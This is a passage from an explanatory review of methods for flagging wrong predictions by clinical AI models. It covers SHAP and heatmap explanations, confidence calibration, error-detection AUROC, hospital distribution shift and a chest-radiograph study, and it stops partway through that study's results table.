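# Detecting errors in clinical AI: post-hoc explanations and internal confidence estimates

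## What it means to detect a clinical model's errors

Hospitals use computer models to estimate patients' risks, read medical images and answer questions about medical records. Some of the predictions are wrong, and often nobody can tell which ones until a test result comes back or the patient's condition changes. Error detection means picking out the predictions that are probably wrong before that happens. Researchers have tried to do this using explanations that accompany a prediction and measures of the model's confidence.

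Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm did not account for his leukemia. She drew blood anyway, at some cost to the patient and some risk of infecting him, and the test came back negative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which retells a Wall Street Journal story of June 2023, quotes her on such alerts: "I can't know why. I just have to do it." UC Davis, however, told the Journal that it recommends the blood draw but does not require it.

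To help Beebe, a warning would have had to arrive with the alert, before the needle. It would have had to concern her case specifically, since the model's average accuracy was no use to her, and it could not have relied on the blood test, which was itself in question. It would also have had to stay silent for most of the correct alerts, or the ward would have had a second alarm to ignore. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set the same requirement for a system in use: a signal that a particular prediction is probably wrong, available without the true answer. The hardest cases are wrong predictions with high confidence scores, which Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, call silent failures.

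Some problems that follow an alert are not errors of this sort. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure who was flagged for sepsis in a Nevada emergency department. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. The nurse, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter and refused, because her failing kidneys could not have cleared the fluid, and a physician ordered a drug instead. The danger came from the treatment that protocol required after the flag and would have been just as great if she did have sepsis, so even a perfect detector of model errors would not have caught it.

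### The models and the signals

Risk models are the oldest and most widespread of the systems covered here. They use data from the electronic health record (EHR), such as laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and diagnoses, to estimate the probability of sepsis, death or readmission. In a federal survey, 71% of US hospitals reported having predictive AI integrated with their EHR in 2024 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare, and 80% used models from their EHR vendor, so hospitals often run models they didn't build.

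Image classifiers take a radiograph, an ultrasound image or a photograph of the skin and return a score for each possible finding. Language models are newer to clinical use. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, for instance, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in ordinary English. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in their electronic health record systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

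A *post-hoc explanation* is a software-generated account of a prediction the model has already made. It can be a heatmap over an X-ray, a list of the record entries that most affected the model's score, or a few sentences of reasons from a language model. SHAP is a common method for scoring record entries, and Grad-CAM is a common method for drawing heatmaps.

*Output confidence* comes from the model's final scores. If a model assigns pneumonia a probability of 0.93 and the hospital's cut-off is 0.5, the difference is a simple measure of confidence. One can also ask a language model to rate its confidence as a number, which is called *stated confidence*.

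*Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. One of the two networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained turns a chest radiograph into a 10-by-10 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. It then averages each of the 1,024 numbers across the grid and combines the averages into 14 final scores, one per finding. Activation-based methods estimate confidence from intermediate numbers like these, usually with a small added classifier called a probe, because they may carry information about reliability that the final scores lose.

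*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) cites an interview study in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. But a certainty score estimates how likely a model's answer is to be correct, while an explanation describes how the model reached that answer and can do so faithfully even when the answer is wrong.

### Wrong and unlucky

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of dying in hospital. About 20 of them will die. If the software turns every risk below 50% into "will survive", an evaluation will count about 20 errors, although the model could not have done better with the information available. A confidence score computed from the same information could not pick out those 20 patients either. At best, it would give all 100 predictions the same 20% chance of being wrong.

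Alerts complicate this further because hospitals may deliberately set a low threshold. If staff would rather draw blood from four healthy patients than miss one with sepsis, they will want an alert at 20% risk, and four out of five alerts at that risk level will be false by design. Studies of error detection mostly don't separate bad decisions from bad luck. Like most, Chapagai and colleagues count a decision as failed whenever it disagrees with the reference label.

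Patients also ignore the difference between an incorrect diagnosis and an unreasonable one. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients of a simulated diagnostic program. The program first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of the symptoms, then changed its diagnosis to celiac disease after more tests. The first diagnosis was incorrect but was the best one available at the time. Satisfaction and trust still fell around the time of the change.

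The unlucky cases result from uncertainty due to chance, which the literature calls data uncertainty or aleatoric uncertainty. The outcome can't be determined from the patient's record, though it might be predictable with information the record lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, points out in Scientific American that models have no information about how a patient walks or answers questions. A nurse at the bedside may therefore foresee an outcome that can't be predicted from the record.

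Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from the model's own limits, typically because its training data included too few similar patients. To measure it, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, trained 200 copies of one neural network, differing only in their random seed. The copies predicted death in hospital from the records of intensive-care patients in Boston and performed about equally well by the usual measures. Yet for some patients, their estimates of the risk of death differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. When the researchers gave each copy its own alert threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths, the copies agreed on whether to raise an alert for one patient but disagreed for another.

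Averaging the copies' predictions hides how much they disagree. A mean risk of 50% might come from 200 copies that all return 50%, or from 100 copies at 10% and 100 at 90%. More records of similar patients would help only in the second case. But disagreement is only a partial guide to error. When a patient's outcome is equally likely to go either way, the copies can agree perfectly and the prediction will still be wrong half the time. Copies that learned from the same records can also share the same mistake. This may be why Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, found that mutual information, a standard measure of disagreement, ranked errors less well than the ensemble's top probability did.

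### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can rank wrong predictions below correct ones, match how often predictions turn out to be correct, or both. A radiologist with time to recheck only fifty scans needs the ranking to choose which ones, while a nurse deciding how seriously to take a single alert needs the score to match the observed frequency.

The usual measure of ranking is the *error-detection AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. This measure is easy to confuse with the ordinary AUROC that nearly every medical AI paper reports, which compares patients who have the disease with patients who do not. A model can do very well on the ordinary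 measure even when its confidence is of little use for identifying which of its alerts are false.

The *risk–coverage curve* shows what a ranking buys in practice. Keep only the most confident share of the predictions (the coverage), hand the rest to a human, and record the error rate among those kept (the risk). Letting a model withhold predictions in this way is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) traces the curve from a single retained prediction up to all of them. The area under it, AURC, condenses the curve into one number, for which *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian diagnoses, gives the formula

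$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions and $r_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident of them. Lower is better. AURC depends on how often the model errs as well as on how well the confidence ranks the errors. Values from different papers are also not always comparable, because some authors normalize the area differently.

The shape of a risk-coverage curve can be more informative than the area under it. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of getting confidence estimates from a medical language model. With the best method, risk rose smoothly from 0 to 0.21 as coverage grew. With another, risk swung between 0.14 and 0.49 over the first half of the coverage range, so withholding the less confident answers removed about as many correct answers as errors.

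*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The standard summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the predictions into $B$ bins of similar confidence, take the gap in each bin between the share correct and the average confidence, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

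$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Calibration is measured over groups of predictions, so it guarantees little about any one patient. The 200 copies that Dusenberry and colleagues trained had an average ECE of only 0.016 on the test patients, even though they disagreed about individual patients.

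An invented example shows how far ranking and calibration can diverge. A hospital's model raises 1,000 alerts, and 400 of them are wrong. This error rate is realistic. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers flagged were false positives, and Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are also false positives.

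Suppose first that 60% of alerts are correct and every alert carries the same confidence, 0.6. This flat score has an ECE of 0, but its error-detection AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. It is perfectly calibrated yet useless for deciding which alerts to doubt. Bungert and colleagues describe the prevention of silent failures as "orthogonal to calibration", and the flat score is a simple example. Real systems can produce nearly flat scores too. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) asked language models to check scan reports for mistakes and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and most ratings were 5.

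Now replace the flat score with one that takes two values.

| Confidence | Alerts | Wrong at the home hospital | Wrong at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 300 | 350 |

At the home hospital, 80% of the upper group and 40% of the lower group are correct, so the ECE is again 0, but the ranking is much better than with the flat score. The upper group contains 400 of the 600 correct alerts, and the lower group contains 300 of the 400 wrong ones. A random correct alert therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability 400/600 × 300/400 = 0.50. The two have equal confidence with probability 0.42, and ties count half, so the error-detection AUROC is about 0.71. If staff act only on the upper group, the error rate among the alerts they act on drops from 40% to 20%. The AURC falls from 0.40 with the flat score to about 0.26, if alerts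 with equal confidence come in random order.

Then the hospital group installs the same model at another site, where 200 alerts in the upper group and 350 in the lower are wrong. The error-detection AUROC, computed the same way, is about 0.65, a modest loss. But the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15, because the alerts marked 0.8 are now correct 60% of the time and those marked 0.4 only 30%. Staff who keep the upper group, expecting one alert in five to be false, will find that two in five are. The AURC rises to about 0.45, mostly because the model now makes more errors at both confidence levels.

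*Recalibration* uses cases with known outcomes to adjust a trained model's scores without retraining it. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies, and temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single constant. In the example, relabeling 0.8 as 0.6 and 0.4 as 0.3 returns the ECE to 0. The AUROC stays at 0.65 because relabeling does not change the order of the alerts. Recalibration also requires labeled cases from the new site, which a hospital lacks on the day it starts using a model.

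Models can also keep their ranking but lose their calibration in real transfers. Chapagai and colleagues took a classifier with thresholds tuned on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health and ran it on radiographs from Stanford. It still ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) above those without, at an ordinary AUROC above 0.82, but the share of edema cases above the threshold fell from 42% to under 1%. Sometimes ranking and calibration both get worse. When Sadib and colleagues moved their thyroid model to a second ultrasound dataset, its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190 and its ordinary AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79. The rule that had sent 31% of images to a radiologist now sent 84%, which is safe enough but leaves few images for the model to handle alone.

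### How the data can shift

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it is now used on. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, a study of hospital records, defines it as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$. Three special cases cover most shifts in hospitals, and several often occur at once.

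In **covariate shift**, the patients differ, so the mix of inputs, $P(x)$, changes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses records from US intensive care units in which one hospital has younger patients and more African American patients than average, while another has older patients. Even if a given record implies the same risk everywhere, the model may have learned that risk poorly for patients who were rare in its training data. Model uncertainty should rise for these patients, so a good confidence score has a fair chance of detecting the problem.

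**Different outcome rates** (label shift) occur when the overall frequency of the outcome, $P(y)$, changes. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, the model's training records come from a Boston hospital where cardiac intensive-care patients deteriorated in about 4.4% of five-minute windows. The rate at the hospital due to receive the model is unknown, and the plan is to estimate it from the first 500 patient-days of use. A change in the outcome rate can greatly affect the share of alerts that are correct. Sadib and colleagues held their thyroid model's performance on benign and malignant nodules fixed and varied only the share of malignant ones. Raising that share from 5% to 70% would raise the proportion of correct biopsy recommendations from 29% to 95%.

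A disease's recorded rate can also jump when its actual rate does not. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives an example from an earlier study. After US authorities introduced new billing codes for sepsis, diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while reported mortality among those patients fell. The meaning of the label had changed along with its frequency.

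**Concept shift** occurs when the same record comes to imply a different risk, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis model from Epic, the EHR vendor, because it was raising spurious alerts. COVID-19 had changed what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital where daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% for this reason while true cases declined.

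A change in software can break the link, just as a change in disease can. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting death in intensive care whose performance suddenly deteriorated when the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision. The new system stored the same measurements in a slightly different form, and the model worked across both systems once researchers modified its inputs. A change in clinicians' habits could have a similar effect. In one study, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when the test was ordered mattered more to a predictive model than the result, so a new routine for ordering blood work could change risk scores even if patients' health stayed the same.

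In imaging, Bungert and colleagues instead distinguish corrupted images, new scanners or sites, and unseen variants of a disease. The EHR categories are more useful for judging confidence, because they indicate what recalibration can fix. If only outcome rates change, the predicted risks mostly need adjusting and the ranking of patients can stay the same, but a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes can make the ranking itself wrong.

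The link between the record and the outcome may also change without leaving a trace in the record. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists differing standards of care between centers and unrecorded factors such as genetic alterations as causes. For example, two patients with identical records might be treated in two hospitals, one of which intervenes earlier and so prevents more deaths. The model computes its prediction, output confidence and activations from the record alone, so these will be the same for both patients, as will any heatmap or feature list. Only outcomes from the second hospital can show that one of the predictions is inaccurate.

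## What explanations and confidence can reveal in principle

Identical records produce identical explanations and confidence scores. This follows from how software computes them, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The arithmetic is short for two common kinds of explanation, SHAP values and class activation maps.

### How SHAP divides a risk score

SHAP starts from a model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and one patient's prediction among the entries in the patient's record. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example in which the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%. Age accounts for +2 of the five extra percentage points, blood pressure for +4 and current medications for −1. In symbols,

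$$f(x)-\bar f=\phi_1+\phi_2+\cdots+\phi_m$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for record $x$, $\bar f$ is its average prediction and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of entry $i$.

SHAP calculates each entry's contribution by adding the patient's entries to the model's input one at a time, filling in the rest with values from other patients, and measuring how much the prediction changes. The change depends on which entries have already been added, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

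A hypothetical sepsis model uses white-cell count, temperature and pulse to assess a patient similar to Melissa Beebe's. Leukemia has raised his white-cell count, and a blood transfusion has given him a fever and a fast pulse. He has no infection, but the model estimates his risk of sepsis at 90%.

| Entries the model has | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| White-cell count | 40% |
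| Temperature | 20% |
| Heart rate | 16% |
| White-cell count and temperature | 70% |
| White-cell count and heart rate | 58% |
| Temperature and heart rate | 34% |
| All three | 90% |

The white-cell count adds 30 points when it comes first, which happens in two of the six possible orders. It adds 50 after temperature alone, 42 after heart rate alone, and 56 when it comes last, which also happens in two orders. Its average over the six orders is 44 points. The same calculation gives 22 points for temperature and 14 for heart rate, and the three contributions add up to the 80-point difference between 10% and 90%.

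The prediction is wrong, but the explanation is accurate, because the white-cell count did raise the score most. Suppose another patient has the same three values and does have sepsis. The model returns 90% again. SHAP also returns 44, 22 and 14 again, because its output depends only on the model, the patient's three values and the other patients' values that fill the gaps. A doctor with both printouts could not tell which patient was infected. Output confidence would not help her, since both scores are 40 points above a 50% threshold.

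### How a heatmap divides an image score

Many image classifiers end in the averaging and combining steps described earlier for chest radiographs. Let the grid have $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and let $A_k(u,v)$ be the $k$-th number at row $u$ and column $v$. The score for finding $c$ is

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$$

where the weights $w_{kc}$ and the constant $b_c$, called the bias, are fixed once training ends. A class activation map applies the same weights before the averaging, so that each position gets a value of its own:

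$$M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)$$

Adding up the map over the whole image then gives

$$\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=HW\,(z_c-b_c)$$

The map's total therefore equals the score minus its bias, up to a constant factor. Chapagai and colleagues use this identity in their chest radiograph study and credit it to Zhou and colleagues. For networks of this kind, Grad-CAM produces the same map on a different scale, with negative values set to zero.

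Suppose the grid is 10 by 10, the bias for pneumonia is −2 and the score is 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%. The map must total 500, whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

The fixed total can be distributed over the heatmap in any way. If most of the 500 lies over a metal marker in the corner of the film, a radiologist has good reason to distrust the result. But if the network mistakes an old scar for pneumonia, the map will be brightest over the scar, inside the lung, where a correct map might also be brightest. The identity fails for networks without the averaging step, including many vision transformers, but their heatmaps are still computed from the model and the image alone.

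### Why a warning signal needs labeled cases

Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the outcome, which none of these formulas include. Measuring how often predictions with a given explanation or confidence score are wrong therefore requires cases with known outcomes.

A hospital with a leukemia ward might review a thousand sepsis alerts and find that three in four were false when the white-cell count contributed more than half of the rise in predicted risk. The SHAP values would then be a useful warning of false alerts at that hospital. The SHAP formula doesn't guarantee this pattern, and a hospital without a leukemia ward might find no pattern or the opposite one.

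Confidence is tied more directly to recorded outcomes than explanations are. Training adjusts a model until its predictions come close to those outcomes, so the predicted probability summarizes many labeled cases. If the model is calibrated, about one in ten of its 90% predictions will be wrong, and staff can use that fact without further study. Training does not similarly adjust how an explanation divides a prediction among the inputs or where a heatmap is brightest. A probe on the model's activations resembles confidence in this respect, because its developers train it on answers they know to be right or wrong.

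An explanation retains detail that a single score discards. Two patients can both have a 90% risk, one because three entries each raised it moderately and the other because a single entry raised it a great deal. If predictions of the second kind are wrong more often, an error detector that uses both the explanation and the score will outperform one that uses only the score. No theorem rules this out, but only testing on labeled cases can show whether it happens for a particular model.

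### When the outcome changes and the record does not

Any relation a hospital learns from labeled cases reflects the place and time those cases came from. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a well-known example from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, in which a pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did better in the training data, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively.

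In this hypothetical example, such a model comes from Hospital A, which sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care. Hospital B installs the model but treats such patients on an ordinary ward. Patients arriving at the two hospitals are alike, and the model uses only what is in their records at admission, before their care differs. The numbers are invented.

| Patients | Predicted risk of death | Deaths at Hospital A | Deaths at Hospital B |
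|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 5% | 5 | 20 |
| 100 without asthma | 10% | 10 | 10 |

With a threshold of 50%, the model predicts survival for all 200 patients, with 95% confidence for those with asthma and 90% for the rest. At Hospital A, the confidence is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC for detecting errors is about 0.59. At Hospital B, the patients with asthma are the most likely to die, even though the model is most confident that they will survive. Wrong predictions double from 15 to 30, and the AUROC drops to about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

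The software shows none of this. Average confidence is 92.5% at both hospitals, and the SHAP values for asthma are the same. If Hospital A requires a doctor to review any prediction with confidence below 92%, the rule selects the 100 patients without asthma, who account for 10 of the 15 deaths there. At Hospital B, the same rule also selects patients without asthma, who account for 10 of the 30 deaths.

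A more sophisticated signal would fail too. Suppose the records have the same distribution $P(x)$ at both hospitals and only $P(y \mid x)$ differs. Any quantity computed from $x$ then has the same distribution at both, so an alarm built on it will go off as often at Hospital A, where nothing is wrong, as at Hospital B. This holds for activations, disagreement among 200 copies of the model and any future explanation method, as long as the record is the only input.

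Outcomes can reveal the change. Twenty deaths among patients for whom the model predicted five would be hard to attribute to chance, but this evidence comes only after the deaths have occurred. Adding the treating ward to the record would also help, because $x$ would then show the difference in care, but the model could not make its prediction until staff had assigned the ward.

How often outcomes change while records stay the same is a separate question, and many real changes do leave some trace. For example, sepsis alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, and anyone counting them could have noticed. But the jump could have meant more sepsis, and it took information about true cases to show that the model had become less reliable.

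### What a clinician can add

The software at Hospital B has only the record, but a doctor there knows more. If the explanation lists asthma as a reason for low risk, she can object that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia, and she knows that her ward gives these patients no special care. She can therefore conclude that the 5% is too low before any patient has died. A bare prediction of 5%, with 95% confidence, would have given her nothing to object to. This is the best argument for explanations, and the limit on label-free signals doesn't apply here because her knowledge of asthma and her ward comes from outside the record.

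*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) compares AI with laboratory tests. Doctors understand the general chemistry behind a blood test but usually can't explain an individual result. With an AI system, they can often get a list of the factors that mattered for a given patient and check it for signs of a false prediction. When a doctor and a model disagree, the list can help settle which of them is wrong.

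Amann and colleagues add that this works mostly for systematic errors, which arise when the training data do not represent the doctor's patients, and much less for random ones. The asthma error is systematic. It affects every patient with asthma at Hospital B, and the faulty reason is on the list each time. But when a patient whose risk was correctly estimated as low dies, the list may contain nothing odd. Amann and colleagues warn that the error will probably go unnoticed if the doctor also expected the patient to live.

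An explanation may help catch a recording error in the patient's own chart, even though recording errors are counted among the sources of random error. Suppose a nurse types 39.7°C instead of 37.9°C. An automatic range check will accept the value, since many patients have a temperature of 39.7°C. If a sepsis alert then lists temperature as the main reason for the patient's high risk, a colleague who has just felt the patient's cool forehead will retake the temperature.

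Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this kind of checking suits health records better than images. A single pixel has no medical meaning. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the network responded to the kidney's shape or to something incidental in the same place. A health record entry such as glucose or body mass index means something by itself, so she can consider whether it should matter for this patient. She can also notice if the model gave no weight to a laboratory result that worries her.

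*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can match exactly on accuracy, calibration and confidence in every test before installation and still behave differently afterwards. The proof uses an input that is always zero in the test data, such as a checkbox for a device that the test hospital doesn't own. If two otherwise identical models give this input different weights, one zero and the other large, they agree on every test patient but disagree as soon as someone ticks the box. Only examining how the models work, such as by measuring how sensitive each is to every input, can tell them apart beforehand.

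The theorem concerns whether to trust a model, while error detection concerns which of its predictions to trust, but both questions arise at the new hospital. SHAP values computed at the test hospital would give the checkbox a contribution of zero for every patient, because its value never varies there. When a patient at the new hospital has the box ticked, the checkbox could rank first among the contributions, and a doctor could see that the risk score rests on something irrelevant. The theorem doesn't overcome the limit illustrated by the asthma model, because in this example the records themselves have changed.

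### False reassurance and false dismissal

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reject the idea that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. Cinà and colleagues, who wrote partly in reply, summarize the paper as arguing that explanations may help people examine a model's general behavior, but that for a single patient, the user often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and falls back on unjustified intuition.

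Explanations have an uncontroversial use in debugging models. Amann and colleagues describe an X-ray model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that appeared to identify high-risk patients but had learned to recognize the machine used for intensive-care patients. Its performance collapsed outside that hospital. A developer who looked at many explanations could have seen the problem before any patient was affected. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* likewise calls debugging the most defensible role for explanations, since they can expose a model that relies on scanner watermarks or motion artifacts.

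The danger is that a doctor will treat a sensible-looking explanation as evidence that the prediction is right. In the sepsis example, the explanation lists a high white-cell count, a fever and a fast pulse, which any doctor would look for. The list would reassure the doctor even though the patient has no infection. Babic and colleagues coined the term "ersatz understanding", quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, for the false sense of knowing how a model works.

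An explanation that contradicts medical knowledge can also lead a doctor to reject good predictions. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a population in which older age raised the risk of kidney disease. When they trained a model on 20,000 hospitalized patients from this population, SHAP showed older age lowering the risk. This was correct for hospitalized patients. Old people enter hospital for many reasons, so a young person in hospital is more likely to be there because of kidney disease. On 100,000 further patients, the model was well calibrated, with an ordinary AUROC of 0.80.

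In the same simulation, insulin prescriptions had the strongest association with the predicted risk, although insulin did not cause the disease. Diabetes caused both the prescriptions and the disease, but it was not an input to the model. Smoking, which was a true cause, ranked last because high blood pressure already carried most of its information. SHAP described the model correctly in each case, but readers would be wrong to take its ranking as a list of causes, as they naturally might.

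This complicates the asthma example too. The explanation "asthma lowers the risk" looks equally absurd at both hospitals, but the 5% prediction is accurate at Hospital A. It stays accurate only while doctors there keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care, and would become false if they took the low score as a reason to stop. Whether a doctor is right to object to the explanation depends on local practice, so she has to know how the hospital treats these patients as well as understand the disease.

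*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025; Journal of Clinical Epidemiology, January 2026 volume) argues that users find it hard not to read explanations as causal, and may then trust a model because its explanations match their beliefs or dismiss it because they don't. The article recommends basing trust on rigorous validation and on studies of whether a model improves shared decisions between doctors and patients.

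Others had made this argument before, and Cinà and colleagues replied to it. They accept that explanations can't replace validation but call the choice between them a false dichotomy, since a hospital can have both. They compare explanations with p-values, which researchers constantly misuse without anyone concluding that statisticians should abandon them. They propose better training as the remedy for misreading explanations.

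Validation measures how often a model is wrong but doesn't identify the patients it is wrong about, which is the problem Beebe faced. If explanations are a poor way to identify those patients, defenders of unexplainable models need to offer another, and the model's confidence is the obvious candidate.

### The same test for confidence

A confident prediction can be wrong by chance. If a model is calibrated, about one in ten of its 90% alerts will be false, and the score can't distinguish those from the rest. High confidence can also result from the error itself. In the earlier example of the mistyped temperature, suppose the model adds 2 to the log-odds of sepsis, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, for each extra degree. The true reading of 37.9°C gives a risk of 10%, but typing 39.7°C adds 3.6 to the log-odds and raises the risk to 80%. A larger typing error would make the model even more confident. Copies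 of the model with similar weights would all shift in the same direction, so their agreement would not reveal the error. In this case, an explanation shown to an attentive nurse would be more useful for catching the error than any confidence score computed from the chart.

At Hospital B, "95% confident" is at least as falsely reassuring as a list of reasons. The figure describes what happened to similar patients at Hospital A, but it is easily read as a guarantee about the current patient. The causal misreadings that worry Carriero and colleagues are less of a problem, since a probability gives clinicians no apparent reason to stop a patient's insulin.

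Confidence is also easier to check than an explanation. A hospital can compare confidence scores with outcomes, and after a few hundred cases it will know whether predictions scored at 90% are correct about 90% of the time. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations have no obvious correct answer to compare them with. This makes it hard to tell whether an explanation describes a model faithfully, but it matters less for error detection, because researchers can turn an explanation into a number, such as the share of a heatmap that falls inside the chest, and count how often predictions with high and low values are wrong.

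*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines software in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The software showed neither the words that had triggered an alert nor its level of confidence, and the authors suspect this is partly why dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts as they should have. They conclude, more cautiously than the 2020 paper by the same lead author, that whether a system needs explanations depends on its users, its setting and how well its developers have validated it. A dispatcher has very little time to weigh reasons compared with a radiologist rechecking scans at the end of the day, because survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions.

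## Computational tests of explanations against the model's own confidence

Without involving clinicians, researchers can test whether explanations reveal errors by summarizing each explanation as a number and comparing that number with known outcomes. But the model's confidence is already available, so an explanation is worth adding only if it reveals errors that confidence does not.

Chapagai and colleagues ran this test on 25,554 chest radiographs. They trained two networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, builds up its representation of an image from small neighboring areas. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, divides the image into squares and relates every square to every other. The researchers then used both networks to classify up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, as present or absent in new radiographs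 from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 classifications, most of them on NIH images. Panels of radiologists had labeled the Stanford and Hanoi images. The NIH labels are less reliable because they come from an automated search of written reports.

### Turning a heatmap into a number

Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrates on the chest, using a score they call anatomical enrichment:

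$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heatmap's total that lies in the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the whole image gives 1. Dividing by the area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tighter frame would raise the chest's share of the heat even if the network behaved the same way.

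Software outlined the lungs and heart to define the chest region, and the researchers widened the outline slightly. On average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal fell inside it. The score is lenient because a map that highlights the wrong lung does as well as one that highlights the correct lung. A stricter check on Stanford images was whether the map's brightest point lay inside the abnormality that a radiologist had outlined. It did for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

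Before the analysis, the researchers wrote down three hypotheses. They expected heatmaps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. They also expected false positives to have less concentrated heatmaps than true positives, and enrichment to improve error detection at the new hospitals when added to the model's own confidence.

They measured confidence in two ways. The margin $m$ is the distance between the predicted probability and the decision threshold, with both converted to log-odds. The mirror gap $g$ is how much the probability changes when the network reads the same radiograph flipped left to right. A logistic regression combined these with enrichment into a single estimate that a decision is correct:

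$$s=\sigma(\gamma_0+\gamma_1|m|+\gamma_2\,g+\gamma_3E)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the weights $\gamma$ were fitted on half of the NIH test patients. The researchers tested the formula with and without $E$ on the other half and at the external hospitals. This setup imitates what a hospital could do before it has labeled cases of its own.

### What the heatmaps added

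The main analysis covered flagged findings, those that a network classified as present. The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting errors, where 0.5 means the score provides no information.

| Network and hospital | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Margin and mirror gap | With enrichment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
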